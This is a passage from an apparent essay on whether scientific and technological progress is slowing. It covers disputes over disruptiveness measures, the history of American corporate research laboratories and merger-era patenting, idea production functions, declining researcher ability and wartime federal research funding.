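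A bug in the plotting software had hidden nearly a million papers with a score of 1 from the original study's charts, though they remained in the calculations. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost vanished. For patents, it became much smaller. The team also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

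Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics checked papers from a different database. The original study's database contained 48 of those 100 papers and had correct reference lists for 45 of them. The study had excluded the other three. They also estimate that a fifth of the critics' sample isn't research. That fifth includes obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which would normally cite anything.

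Park and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the critics' data, excluding entries that lacked references. Average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, team size rose by 28 percentile points. With the critics' statistical model and the original data, the fall was nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one.

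This is a good reply to the claim that missing references explain everything. The critics also seem to have retreated a little. Their 2024 title called dataset errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the version *Nature* published in August 2026 says only that they can partially drive it, as the title of Park, Leahey and Funk's *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026) shows.

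But removing papers with no references doesn't correct for the growth in other papers' reference lists, which Huang and Xie's argument implies would lower the average by itself. Park and colleagues did adjust for citation habits in some of their calculations, and they cite nearly 100 other studies that found a decline. Studies that use the same index may share its faults, so the most useful are those that analyse the text of papers or look at which companies get displaced. Some studies also find rising disruption in young fields such as AI, which would be surprising if longer reference lists explained the whole trend.

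The two sides have not settled the matter, but Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, sees signs of a possible compromise. Curry and Waltman think the dispute would have been easier to resolve if the original database had been open to everyone, because the critics had to use a different one.

Even a real decline in the average disruptiveness score wouldn't necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. If scientists publish 1,000 papers a year and 100 are disruptive, the share is 10%. If they later publish 10,000 a year and 100 are disruptive, the share falls to 1%, but the number of breakthroughs is the same. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, likewise describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. A forecaster needs to know how many breakthroughs happen each year, which the average score doesn't measure.

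### Does age matter?

The burden of knowledge would do more damage if researchers had their most original ideas when young, because longer training would use up their best years. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports that a study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and others found that scientists became less likely to produce disruptive work as they aged. Older scientists also cited older papers. After the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, the average age of the papers American scholars cited rose relative to Britain, where academics still had to retire at 65.

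However, citing old papers doesn't necessarily show a lack of originality. Wu and colleagues found the same habit in small teams and interpreted it as a sign of deeper searching. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) also reports research that challenges the idea that scientists become less innovative with age. Much of this work relies on disputed citation measures, so it is too early to conclude that longer training deprives science of its best ideas.

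### Small teams inside big companies

Studies of team size count the names on a paper or patent and ignore who employs those people. A company with 1,000 researchers could divide them into 200 teams of five or put them all on one project. Its team sizes would be very different in the two cases, even though it employs the same number of people. A physics paper with 1,000 authors may involve a hundred universities, each employing only a small share of them.

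Many corporate inventions came from small groups. According to the Mises Institute, a small team at DuPont invented nylon, a standard example of what a large company can do. More than half of American industrial laboratories in the 1950s employed fewer than 15 scientists, and most of those scientists did routine or development work. So even if small teams are more disruptive, research doesn't necessarily become less original when it moves into companies.

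A small team inside a company may still behave differently from an independent one, because the company can choose or cancel its projects. Wu and colleagues found that among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may have preferred safe proposals, or the teams may have felt bound to do what they had promised. Company budgets may have the same effect, though this is a guess. A company that wants original work from its small teams would probably have to let them change their plans.

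## What changed when companies built research laboratories?

In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of the patent department at the American Bell Telephone Company, wrote that keeping a staff of professional inventors "never will pay commercially". By the late 1960s Bell Labs, which grew out of the same telephone business, employed 15,000 people, 1,200 of them with doctorates, according to Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the industrial R&D lab* (2020). The shift to corporate laboratories is a reason to expect future technology sooner only if the laboratories made discoveries that people elsewhere wouldn't have made at about the same time.

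### From buying inventions to making them

Large American companies of Lockwood's day bought most of their inventions. Some had laboratories, but mainly to test materials, check quality and judge outside inventions. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes how relying on outside inventions became harder as technology grew more complex. In the 1910s DuPont, then an explosives company, repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because its staff didn't understand them well enough. It eventually needed a joint venture with a British manufacturer that did.

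General Electric's control of electric lighting rested on Thomas Edison's carbon-filament bulb. The German chemist Walther Nernst then invented a lamp that was 50% more efficient and needed no vacuum, and General Electric's rival Westinghouse bought the rights. In 1900 General Electric's managers approved a research laboratory. William Coolidge developed a longer-lasting tungsten filament there in 1906, and in 1913 Irving Langmuir filled the bulb with inert gas to stop it blackening.

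By 1940 about 2,300 American companies had laboratories, with some 71,800 staff. Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, calculates that companies' share of US patents rose from under 10% in 1880 to 57% in 1940, and their share of the most original and influential patents rose from 19% to 78%. These shares don't show whether the country was inventing more or companies had just taken over work that individuals used to do.

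### Who gains from a better lamp?

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms have an advantage in innovation because they can spread the cost of research over more sales and afford longer, riskier projects. Saving one cent per light bulb is worth $10,000 to a company that makes a million bulbs a year, and $1 million to one that makes 100 million. A dominant company can also keep more of the profit from an invention because it has fewer rivals to copy the invention.

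By contrast, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a dominant company gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. Suppose a new lamp would earn its maker $10 million a year. A newcomer would gain the full $10 million. A company that already earns $8 million a year from the old lamp would lose those sales, so it would gain only $2 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $3 million a year, only the newcomer will do it.

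The dominant company has more reason to introduce the new lamp itself if it expects someone else to do so, because it would lose its old sales either way. General Electric was in roughly this position when it built its laboratory.

Economists have found it hard to test these arguments by comparing large firms with small ones, because a successful invention can make a small firm large. They need a case in which companies grew suddenly for reasons unrelated to research.

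### A price war and a loophole

Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,600 American firms merged into giants such as US Steel and International Harvester. Creanza treats this merger wave as a natural experiment, an event that changed some companies and not others for reasons that had little to do with the outcome being studied.

Companies merged mostly to keep prices up. During the depression of 1893–97, wholesale prices fell by more than 15%, and manufacturers with high fixed costs undercut each other to keep their factories busy. They could no longer legally agree to keep prices up, but from 1895 the courts made clear that they could merge. Bankers encouraged these mergers and sometimes took up to 20% of the new company's capitalisation as profit. Industrialists organised only about one in twelve of the major mergers.

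One such price war led the McCormick and Deering companies to merge with three smaller makers of farm machinery in 1902, forming International Harvester. The five firms together received 12.8 patents a year before the merger, and the new company received 48.1 a year afterwards. It also raised its prices, and in 1924 it introduced the Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor.

Patenting was rising in many industries, so one company's history can't show what would have happened without the merger. Creanza therefore reconstructed 265 mergers, which combined 9.8 firms on average, and divided them by whether any of the firms had received a patent between 1885 and 1894. In 94 cases, at least one had. Creanza compared these 94 mergers with unmerged firms that worked in the same broad area of technology and were about as large as the individual firms that merged. He weighted the unmerged firms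 so that their patent records before 1895 were similar to those of the merged firms.

For the years before a merger, he added up the patents of all the firms that later joined, so a merged company couldn't look more inventive simply because it contained more firms. He then estimated the effect as

$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

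where $M$ is the average number of patents a year for the merged companies and $C$ is the average for the comparison group. If merged companies went from 2 patents a year to 10 while the others went from 2 to 4, the effect would be 6.

The actual estimate was also about 6 more patents a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 9.7. That gain is about three times the merging firms' earlier output, so their patenting roughly quadrupled. They also produced an additional 0.56 "breakthroughs" a year, or about one every two years, after previously averaging roughly one a decade. The gains peaked after 15 to 20 years.

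The other 171 mergers involved only firms that had received no patents in the decade before 1895. Creanza compared them with manufacturers that had neither patented nor merged, taken from an investors' manual of 1900. By 1930, 52% of the merged companies and 20% of the others had received at least one patent.

From 1885 to 1894, patenting by the firms that bankers later merged followed the same path as the comparison group's. This suggests that bankers did not simply pick firms that were about to become more inventive, since patenting by such firms would be expected to start rising early. Creanza also simulated mergers by combining unmerged firms at random, and the real mergers outperformed the simulated ones by about as much as in the main estimate.

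### One patent in ten

Creanza's "breakthroughs" are more ordinary than the word suggests, because thousands of patents can qualify in a single year. He counts a patent as a breakthrough if it is in the top 10% on a score developed by Bryan Kelly and co-authors, after adjusting for when the patent appeared. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

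This measure has an advantage over citations because inventors of the period rarely cited earlier patents. But a company could raise its original patent's score by filing many follow-up patents in similar language, and large companies file more follow-ups. The 0.56 is therefore good evidence that merged companies produced more influential patents, but weaker evidence about inventions on the scale of the transistor.

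The study also can't separate a company's size from its power over the market, since the mergers increased both. Companies that captured more than 70% of their market gained 1.57 breakthroughs a year, almost three times the average. Schumpeter would have expected this, but these may also have been the largest and best-run mergers. The mergers also brought new management and better access to finance, which Creanza counts as part of the effect of becoming big.

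### Better laboratories or better inventors?

Merged companies were much more likely to build laboratories. By 1930, 35% of merged companies with earlier patents had at least one laboratory with a known founding date, compared with under 3% of the comparison group. About half of the merged companies' extra breakthroughs came from inventors who lived within 50 km of one of the company's laboratories. Another 30% came from inventors who lived further away but whose patents went to companies with laboratories, perhaps because laboratory staff helped choose which outside inventions to buy.

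Living near a laboratory doesn't prove that someone worked there, and a company with a laboratory might simply have attracted better inventors. To separate the two explanations, Creanza followed inventors who changed companies between 1875 and 1950. His model is

$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the output of inventor $i$ in year $t$, with better patents counting for more. The term $\alpha_i$ is the part of output that an inventor carries from job to job, $\psi_j$ is the part that goes with company $j$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. If most people become more productive when they join a certain company and less productive when they leave, the model attributes the difference to the company. If one inventor does well everywhere, it attributes that to the inventor.

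The data covered about 94,000 inventors and 18,000 companies. Inventors at companies with laboratories produced about 22% more than those at other companies. They were, if anything, slightly less able, so hiring better inventors doesn't explain the difference.

Creanza also looked at some 14,000 inventors who left a company without a laboratory. Those who moved to a company with one did better afterwards than those who moved to another company without one, by 0.12 on a logarithmic scale, or very roughly 13%. The two groups had been equally productive before they moved.

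This is fairly convincing evidence against the idea that laboratories only attracted talent, but it doesn't prove that they caused the gain. Companies chose whether to build laboratories, and well-managed companies may have been more likely to build them. An inventor with a promising new idea might also have chosen a company with the equipment to develop it.

Even if laboratories caused the whole difference, a gain of 13 or 22% per inventor is far too small to explain a fourfold rise in a merged company's patents. Most of that rise presumably came from employing more inventors or buying more of their patents. Those inventors may have been drawn away from other work, so the country may have gained less than the companies did.

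### What the country gained

To estimate the effect on American invention as a whole, Creanza compared fields of technology. He sorted the older fields into 977 groups and counted a group as exposed to the mergers if the merging firms held any patents in it before 1895. For fields with no patents before 1895, he checked whether the merging firms had been active in closely related fields.

Across the older fields, exposure added 0.37 breakthroughs per field per year, but the confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.90, so the true effect could be zero. The science-based fields, such as chemistry, metallurgy and electronics, gained about 3.5 a year. In new fields that were not science-based, exposure cut the chance of a first breakthrough in any given year by 32%.

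| Fields | Change in breakthroughs, 1905–1940 |
|---|---|
| Science-based | +30% |
| Other | −7% |
| All | +13% |

Creanza calls these totals back-of-the-envelope calculations. A 13% gain over 36 years equals just under five extra years of breakthroughs at the rate he estimates America would have had without the mergers.

When he left out the merged companies' own patents, the gain in the older science-based fields fell only from about 3.5 to 3.3 a year, so nearly all of the gain came from other companies and individuals. They may have learned from the big laboratories, or worked harder because a large company might buy the result. But the merging firms may also have been active in parts of chemistry and electronics that were about to grow anyway. Patenting in exposed and unexposed fields had followed similar trends before the mergers, which makes that explanation less likely but does not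 rule it out.

The losses elsewhere fit Arrow's argument quite well. In a field that advances by small mechanical improvements, a dominant company can use patents to keep newcomers out without fearing that a scientific discovery will overtake it.

Creanza is cautious about applying these results to the present. Before the Second World War the US government funded almost no research, and American universities were behind European ones in important fields, so large companies were filling a gap. The country now has many strong universities, so the same corporate laboratory might be less valuable today.

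### Families, craftsmen and engineers

The merger wave ended in 1904, but the way Americans invented changed fastest in the 1920s. *Inventing modern invention* digitised half a million pages of patent yearbooks, covering about 1.6 million patents, and matched the inventors to census records and the companies to surveys of laboratories. In the nineteenth century most inventors were craftsmen, and those who worked together were often relatives. In the early 1920s, teams of engineers began to replace them.

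Companies and their laboratories accounted for almost all of the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945. Laboratory teams were more likely to work together repeatedly and over long distances. They were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to patent combinations of technologies that nobody had patented before, an increase of over 60% on the usual rate. New combinations aren't necessarily useful, but this is evidence that early corporate laboratories did more than refine what lone inventors had started.

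The same study found that members of laboratory teams had more similar skills than members of other teams. This is somewhat surprising if laboratories were meant to bring different specialists together, although the members may have been alike mainly in having a technical education. The new system also had far fewer women and immigrants among its inventors. If companies overlooked capable people from these groups, they lost research that those people could have done.

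Companies had owned many patents since the late nineteenth century, yet large teams of engineers in corporate laboratories were very rare before 1920. The study takes no firm position on why this changed. One likely influence was the First World War, when the British navy blocked German exports and American companies realised how much they depended on German chemicals and dyes. Mergers probably created companies that could afford big laboratories, and the war gave more of them a reason to build one.

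### Cleveland and New York

Other historians doubt that the laboratories were as superior as their later dominance suggests. Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal (2009), in *The Reorganization of Inventive Activity in the United States*, took random samples of patents and looked up the companies that acquired them. In 1928–29, companies with at least $10 million in assets acquired 20.5% of patents, up from 3.4% in 1910–11. But companies too small to appear in the national financial manuals acquired 22.1%, up from 13.5%.

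Large and small companies led in different regions. Around New York and Pennsylvania, large companies acquired 32.5% of patents and small ones 19.5%. In the region around the Great Lakes, which includes Cleveland and Detroit, small companies led with 27.5%, compared with 19.7% for large ones. Many of the small companies there had an inventor among their owners or directors, and local investors supplied the money. Each region produced about a third of the country's patents.

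Lamoreaux and colleagues also found little sign that the laboratories' patents were better. Inventors between 1975 and 2002 cited 25% of the patents that large companies with laboratories had acquired in 1928–29, compared with 32% of those that the small companies had acquired. More than a third of the patents that large companies with laboratories acquired came from inventors who lived in states without any of those laboratories. Large companies were already specialising in advanced technology by 1910–11, when few had a laboratory.

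During the Great Depression, small companies were much more likely than large ones to go bankrupt, reorganise or disappear from the financial manuals between 1929 and 1935, and the Great Lakes region suffered more than New York. Large companies had little reason to build new factories, but they founded 590 laboratories between 1929 and 1936, almost as many as in the previous decade. Employment in industrial laboratories grew nearly fivefold between 1927 and 1940. Government contracts during the Second World War also favoured large companies with laboratories. The published version by Lamoreaux and her co-authors, *The Reorganization of Inventive Activity in the United States* (2011), concludes that the dominance of large companies owed more to the Depression's damage to their rivals than to any inherent advantage of in-house research.

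The Depression can't explain the gains Creanza measured at individual companies, since most of those gains came before 1929 and his company data stop in 1930. But his national totals run to 1940, so part of the 13% may reflect what happened to small companies in the 1930s.

The two studies also use different comparisons. Creanza asks what the merged firms would have done if they had stayed separate, and most had hardly been inventing before merging. Lamoreaux and her co-authors compare large companies with small ones that inventors had often founded to exploit their own ideas. A laboratory could easily be better at inventing than a typical harvester factory but no better than a good start-up in Cleveland.

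They disagree more directly about the quality of patents. By Creanza's measure, over 20% of patents from inventors near a company's own laboratory were breakthroughs, compared with 11% at companies without laboratories and 6% of patents that no company owned. His measure seems more reliable here than the citations from fifty years later that Lamoreaux and her co-authors use, because those depend on which technologies survived. They admit that nobody in their later period cited Lee de Forest's patents on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which were among the most important of their time.

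Together, the studies suggest that laboratories increased invention, particularly in science-based fields, but by less than companies' rising share of patents implies. Suppose companies and independent inventors each produce 50 inventions a year, and a financial crisis cuts the independents' output to 20. The companies' share rises from 50% to 71%, even though they invent no more than before and total output has fallen by 30%.

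### The retreat from science

If moving research into companies sped up progress, moving it out might have slowed progress down. From about 1980, large American companies withdrew from much of their scientific research. Arora and colleagues distinguish research, which produces new knowledge, from development, which turns knowledge into products. Research fell from about 30% of companies' total research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015.

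Listed American companies that did research and development published 20% fewer scientific papers per company each decade between 1980 and 2006. Fortune 500 companies won 41% of *R&D* magazine's awards for the year's best innovations in 1971, but only 6% in 2006. In the 1960s DuPont's central laboratory published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology combined, but DuPont closed the laboratory in 2016.

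Total spending on research and development and the number of corporate patents both kept growing, so the change did not show up in either figure.

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto shows why managers lost interest. In the 1970s its staff built the first computer with a graphical interface and the first laser printer, but other companies, including Apple and Microsoft, made much of the money from its ideas. Such research takes a long time, and managers who aren't scientists can't easily tell whether it is going well. Scientists can't do it under pressure for quick results, but if managers leave them alone, the work may drift away from anything the company can sell.

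These difficulties had always existed, so something else must have changed around 1980. Arora and his co-authors point to stronger competition, products that went out of date sooner and more demanding investors. Companies could also buy more from outside, since universities were producing much more science and start-ups were turning some of it into products. Works in Progress adds that ideas probably reach competitors faster than before, which reduces the reward for having them first.

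Arora and his co-authors think universities and start-ups haven't fully replaced corporate laboratories. University scientists often follow their curiosity, and their findings need much more work to become useful products. A small company may be unable to pay for many kinds of specialists before it has anything to sell. The team that invented the transistor at Bell Labs included physicists, chemists and metallurgists, and its employer could wait for the result.

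They also observe that the rise and fall of corporate laboratories roughly matches that of American productivity growth. Output per hour grew by 1.79% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in about 43 years at the 1970–2014 rate.

This is suggestive, but two changes of speed in 150 years aren't enough to identify a cause. Electric power and cars were also spreading across the United States in the middle period, and both were invented before most of the laboratories existed. Falling research productivity could have slowed growth after 1970 even if every laboratory had stayed open.

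Still, the retreat weakens the claim that large companies increasingly do what individual discoverers once did. For about thirty years, they pulled back from scientific research, until technology companies began hiring AI researchers in large numbers. A trend measured over those decades already includes the effect of the retreat, so a return to corporate science could make progress faster than the trend implies.

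### Sharing Bell's patents

A company that discovers a lot can still slow others down by controlling its discoveries. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business. According to Lamoreaux and colleagues, AT&T patented almost everything its employees invented, partly because even a minor patent could block a rival.

The US government began an antitrust case against AT&T in 1949, and the company settled in 1956 by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. Works in Progress reports that AT&T had to license 7,820 patents free of charge, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. This let other companies build on Bell's existing inventions. Creanza cites a study of the aftermath by Martin Watzinger and co-authors as evidence that the end of Bell's control helped innovation.

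The benefit to other companies is expected, because cancelling almost any large set of patents would help those who want to use them. It is harder to tell whether companies then do less research for fear of losing their patents too. Suppose free access lets other companies make ten more inventions a year. The country still gains if large companies make five fewer, but it loses if they make fifteen fewer, and some of that loss may appear only decades later. Works in Progress suggests that the decree and later antitrust cases did discourage corporate research, but doesn't measure how much.

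Arora and his co-authors have suggested that antitrust enforcement can also encourage corporate research, because a company that can't easily buy its competitors may decide to invent more for itself. Antitrust policy could therefore explain both the growth of corporate laboratories and their decline, which makes it hard to use in a forecast.

Control over inventors could matter as much as control over patents. In the earlier example, a company earns $8 million a year from its old lamp, and an inventor's start-up threatens those sales. The company could profitably pay the inventor several million dollars a year to work on something else, even if nobody ever made the new lamp. A count of corporate researchers would rise by one, although the new lamp would arrive later than if the company had not hired the inventor.

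## How much more progress does a larger research effort buy?

A company that doubles its research staff will rarely make discoveries twice as fast, even if it gives everyone useful work. Some of the new people will repeat what their colleagues are doing, and earlier researchers may have solved the easier problems. Economists describe both effects with an idea production function, an equation that links the growth of knowledge to research effort and to the stock of knowledge already reached. A common form is

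$$g_A = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the stock of knowledge, $g_A$ is its yearly growth rate, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) reflects duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, no work is duplicated, and twice as many researchers double the growth rate. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the growth rate, because $4^{0.5} = 2$.

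The exponent $\beta$ (beta) reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose a team adds 10 units of knowledge a year to a stock of 100, a growth rate of 10%. When the stock reaches 200, the team still adds 10 units a year if $\beta$ is 1, so growth falls to 5%. If $\beta$ is 2, the team adds only 5 units and growth falls to 2.5%. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the team adds about 14 units because the earlier ideas help it, but growth still falls to about 7%. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, call the case with $\beta$ below 1 "standing on the shoulders of giants" and the case with $\beta$ above 1 "fishing out".

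### Counting researchers by their wages

Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average wage of a skilled worker, as Goldschlag and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group explain. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest on equipment. They measured results by growth rates, such as the yearly percentage rise in chip density or crop yields.

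Chips have improved at a roughly constant 35% a year since the early 1970s, while the number of chip researchers has risen 18-fold. Farming looks similar. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* that crop research grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year and corn yield growth apparently slowed.

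Research productivity across the whole economy has fallen by about 5% a year, which matches the halving roughly every 13 years that Fisher and Severini cite. Research effort must therefore grow by about 5% a year to hold growth constant, which means doubling every $\ln 2/0.05 \approx 14$ years. If one worker in fifty did research at the start and the workforce stayed the same size, research would need the entire workforce within about 80 years.

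A yearly figure can mislead, though, because in the equation ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, regardless of how long that growth takes. Chip density has doubled so often that each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. At its 1970–2014 growth rate, American output per hour takes about 43 years to double. If effort has to double every 14 years, each doubling of output per hour needs about eight times the effort of the last. The comparison is rough because output per hour also depends on machinery, but it implies that $\beta/\lambda$ is about 0.2 for chips and 3 for the economy. The same proportional increase in effort should eventually produce far more progress in chip density than in general productivity.

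Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on the units used to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage growth for a given number of researchers as the benchmark. Measured by transistors added to a chip, today's researchers are far more productive than those of 1971. When people at a conference raised this objection with Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, he replied that a discovery typically improves a chip by a percentage. An idea that fits 5% more transistors on a chip adds 250 to a chip with 5,000 and 500,000 to one with 10 million. His answer is convincing for chips, and a forecaster who extends a percentage trend has to use percentages anyway.

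### One history, two equations

Past trends can't reveal $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. When knowledge grows at a constant rate, the equation implies

$$\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$$

so the data show only the ratio of the two. If effort has grown three times as fast as knowledge, $\lambda$ could be 1 and $\beta$ could be 3, but $\lambda$ could equally be 0.25 and $\beta$ 0.75.

If research effort suddenly doubles, knowledge immediately grows twice as fast in the first case but only 19% faster in the second, because $2^{0.25} \approx 1.19$. In both cases the extra growth fades as researchers use up the easier ideas. If effort stays at twice the level it would otherwise have had, knowledge ends up about 26% higher than it would have been, though this takes much longer in the second case. Forecasting what a larger effort will achieve within ten years therefore requires knowing why research productivity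 fell.

### Phosphorus and element 117

The most obvious explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Alexander points out that an alchemist discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century by studying his own urine. To make element 117, scientists needed an accelerator in Tennessee, a nuclear reactor and a second accelerator in Russia, and an international team to analyse the data.

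Chollet thinks progress in most fields is linear, and he used a small simulation to try to show why a growing number of scientists hasn't sped it up. He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact per researcher falls exponentially, which cancels out the exponential growth in the number of researchers and leaves linear progress.

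His numbers don't support this. An exponential fall from 801 to 310 would continue to about 120, not 246. The three researchers' combined impact is 1.7 times the first one's, close to the square root of three. If total impact grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a field that adds 5% more researchers a year will increase its total impact by about 2.5% a year. Impact would still grow exponentially, but more slowly than the number of researchers, until the field began to run out of discoveries.

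Chollet warns that he had no data for the model, and he describes linear progress as a general impression. For example, he thinks physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. He also wrote in 2012 that AI had progressed slowly and linearly since the 1950s, a claim that would be hard to defend now.

### Half as able?

Research productivity could also fall because the average researcher has become less able. If a field first attracts the people best at it, expansion brings in less able people. At the conference Alexander attended, some participants took this to an extreme and argued that five geniuses and 500,000 careerists would achieve no more than five geniuses and five careerists.

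Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect from earnings. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and the share doing research roughly tripled. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, researchers about to leave the field earned around 8% less than those who stayed. This suggests that people on the borderline between research and other jobs are less able than the typical researcher. Pay also became more unequal among researchers, as one would expect if a wider range of people had entered the profession.

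Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these facts and calculated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In a later version of the study (Ekerdt and Wu 2026), they put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, and at 37.6% since 1970. An alternative calculation, which attributes all differences between immigrant and US-born researchers to ability, gives 31.7%. They treat this as a bound at best, because it implies that the average immigrant is a more able researcher than 95% of US-born workers.

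A fall of about half in researchers' average ability over 60 years is roughly 1.2% a year, a quarter of the 5% annual fall in research productivity. The rest needs another explanation. But average ability should stop falling once the share of workers in research stops rising, whereas ideas may keep getting harder to find. Earlier studies treated the whole decline in research productivity as permanent. When Ekerdt and Wu separated the two effects, standard models predicted a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

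The estimate relies on the assumptions that pay reflects ability and that the underlying spread of ability has not changed since 1960. Other evidence points in the same direction. Scientists and engineers in a group of young Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower aptitude scores than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu warn that the burden of knowledge could also explain the drop in citations, if inventors now take longer to become productive.

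If they are right, a company that persuades 1,000 people to become researchers adds less to research than 1,000 average researchers would. It can avoid this by hiring the best people from universities and other companies, but then the total research effort doesn't rise.

### More time or more people?

Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people organise research. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes him as saying that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". He thinks that progress in AI depends on finding very bright researchers and letting them explore, and that governments fail when they demand a progress report within two years. He accepts that the chip maker Intel may need ever more researchers to keep up its pace, but doubts that Intel is typical.

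Another of his explanations is that discoveries have to wait for one another. If a treatment requires ten successive discoveries and each takes two years, the treatment will take 20 years whether 100 laboratories work on it or 1,000. In the equation, $\lambda$ would then be close to zero.

Some people at Alexander's conference similarly blamed years of insecure postdoctoral work and constant grant applications. Alexander objects that bad universities can't explain why marathon records haven't fallen faster, even though the number of marathons has grown from two in 1900 to more than 800. This is a weak reply, because runners face physical limits that may have nothing to do with what slows scientists.

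A better test is whether similar people achieve much more in a better organisation. The early corporate laboratories Creanza studied raised an inventor's output by roughly 13 to 22%. That gain is useful but far smaller than an 18-fold fall in research productivity. These laboratories predate modern grant systems, so the gain from escaping those systems could be larger.

### Ideas that don't spread

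The last explanation is that researchers are as productive as ever but growth statistics don't show it. Goldschlag and Ozimek describe a study, co-authored by Goldschlag, that followed research spending, patents and growth at American companies for more than four decades. The study found that companies got at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and that an idea still contributed about as much to a company's growth. But something else was slowing the growth of all companies, whether or not they had new ideas.

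The study doesn't identify the cause. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest that ideas may spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, that fewer people start businesses as the labour force grows more slowly, or that large companies use political connections to hold back competitors.

This explanation can't account for chips, where density directly measures the result, and it depends on patents being a fair measure of ideas. It is more plausible for the economy as a whole. If it is right, extra research would still produce extra discoveries, but they might take a long time to change how most people live or work.

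### Why isn't everyone a millionaire?

Alexander thinks Bloom's results shouldn't have been surprising, because people should expect constant growth from exponentially rising effort by default. He considers an economy that grew by about 2% a year in 1930 and has since multiplied its researchers by 25. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would now be 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned over $40 million in 2018.

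He concludes that only the growing difficulty of discoveries can explain such a general pattern. He rules out a shortage of geniuses because a larger population should contain more of them. He admits he can't explain why effort rises at just the rate that keeps growth constant, but he thinks people who bet against long-standing trends have a poor record.

His example is a good argument against a model in which $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. It is much weaker evidence for choosing among the other models, because a low $\lambda$ or a fall in average ability would also prevent 50% growth. It also comes from a long period in which effort rose fairly steadily, so it isn't evidence of what happens when effort suddenly rises much faster.

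### The wartime research office

The Second World War produced such a rise in the United States. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and other scientific leaders persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for military research, which expanded in 1941 into the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of all its contracts. There were more than 2,200 with companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the wartime peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

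The office supported work on radar, rockets, early computing, malaria treatments and mass-produced penicillin. Much of the research took place in new central laboratories at universities, where scientists worked on specific problems and stayed in contact with manufacturers and military users.

Gross and Sampat grouped patents into clusters by county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s came from the office's contracts, then compared patenting before and after the war. Clusters with high and low shares had followed similar trends until the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding. In general, a doubling of the office's share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

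Middlesex County, the centre of radar research, was an extreme case. Its electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back afterwards, but by 1960 they had reached ten times their pre-war level.

The idea production function alone would not have predicted this later growth. If effort rises for five years and then returns to its old path, growth should afterwards be slower than it would have been, because researchers will have used up some of the easier ideas. Instead, the wartime money attracted more effort. Gross and Sampat found that neither follow-up work on the office's inventions nor patents by the participating people and companies explained the later growth. New companies started up in these places or moved there, and patenting rose even without continued government money. The patent counts are therefore evidence that research grew, but not that each researcher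 achieved more.

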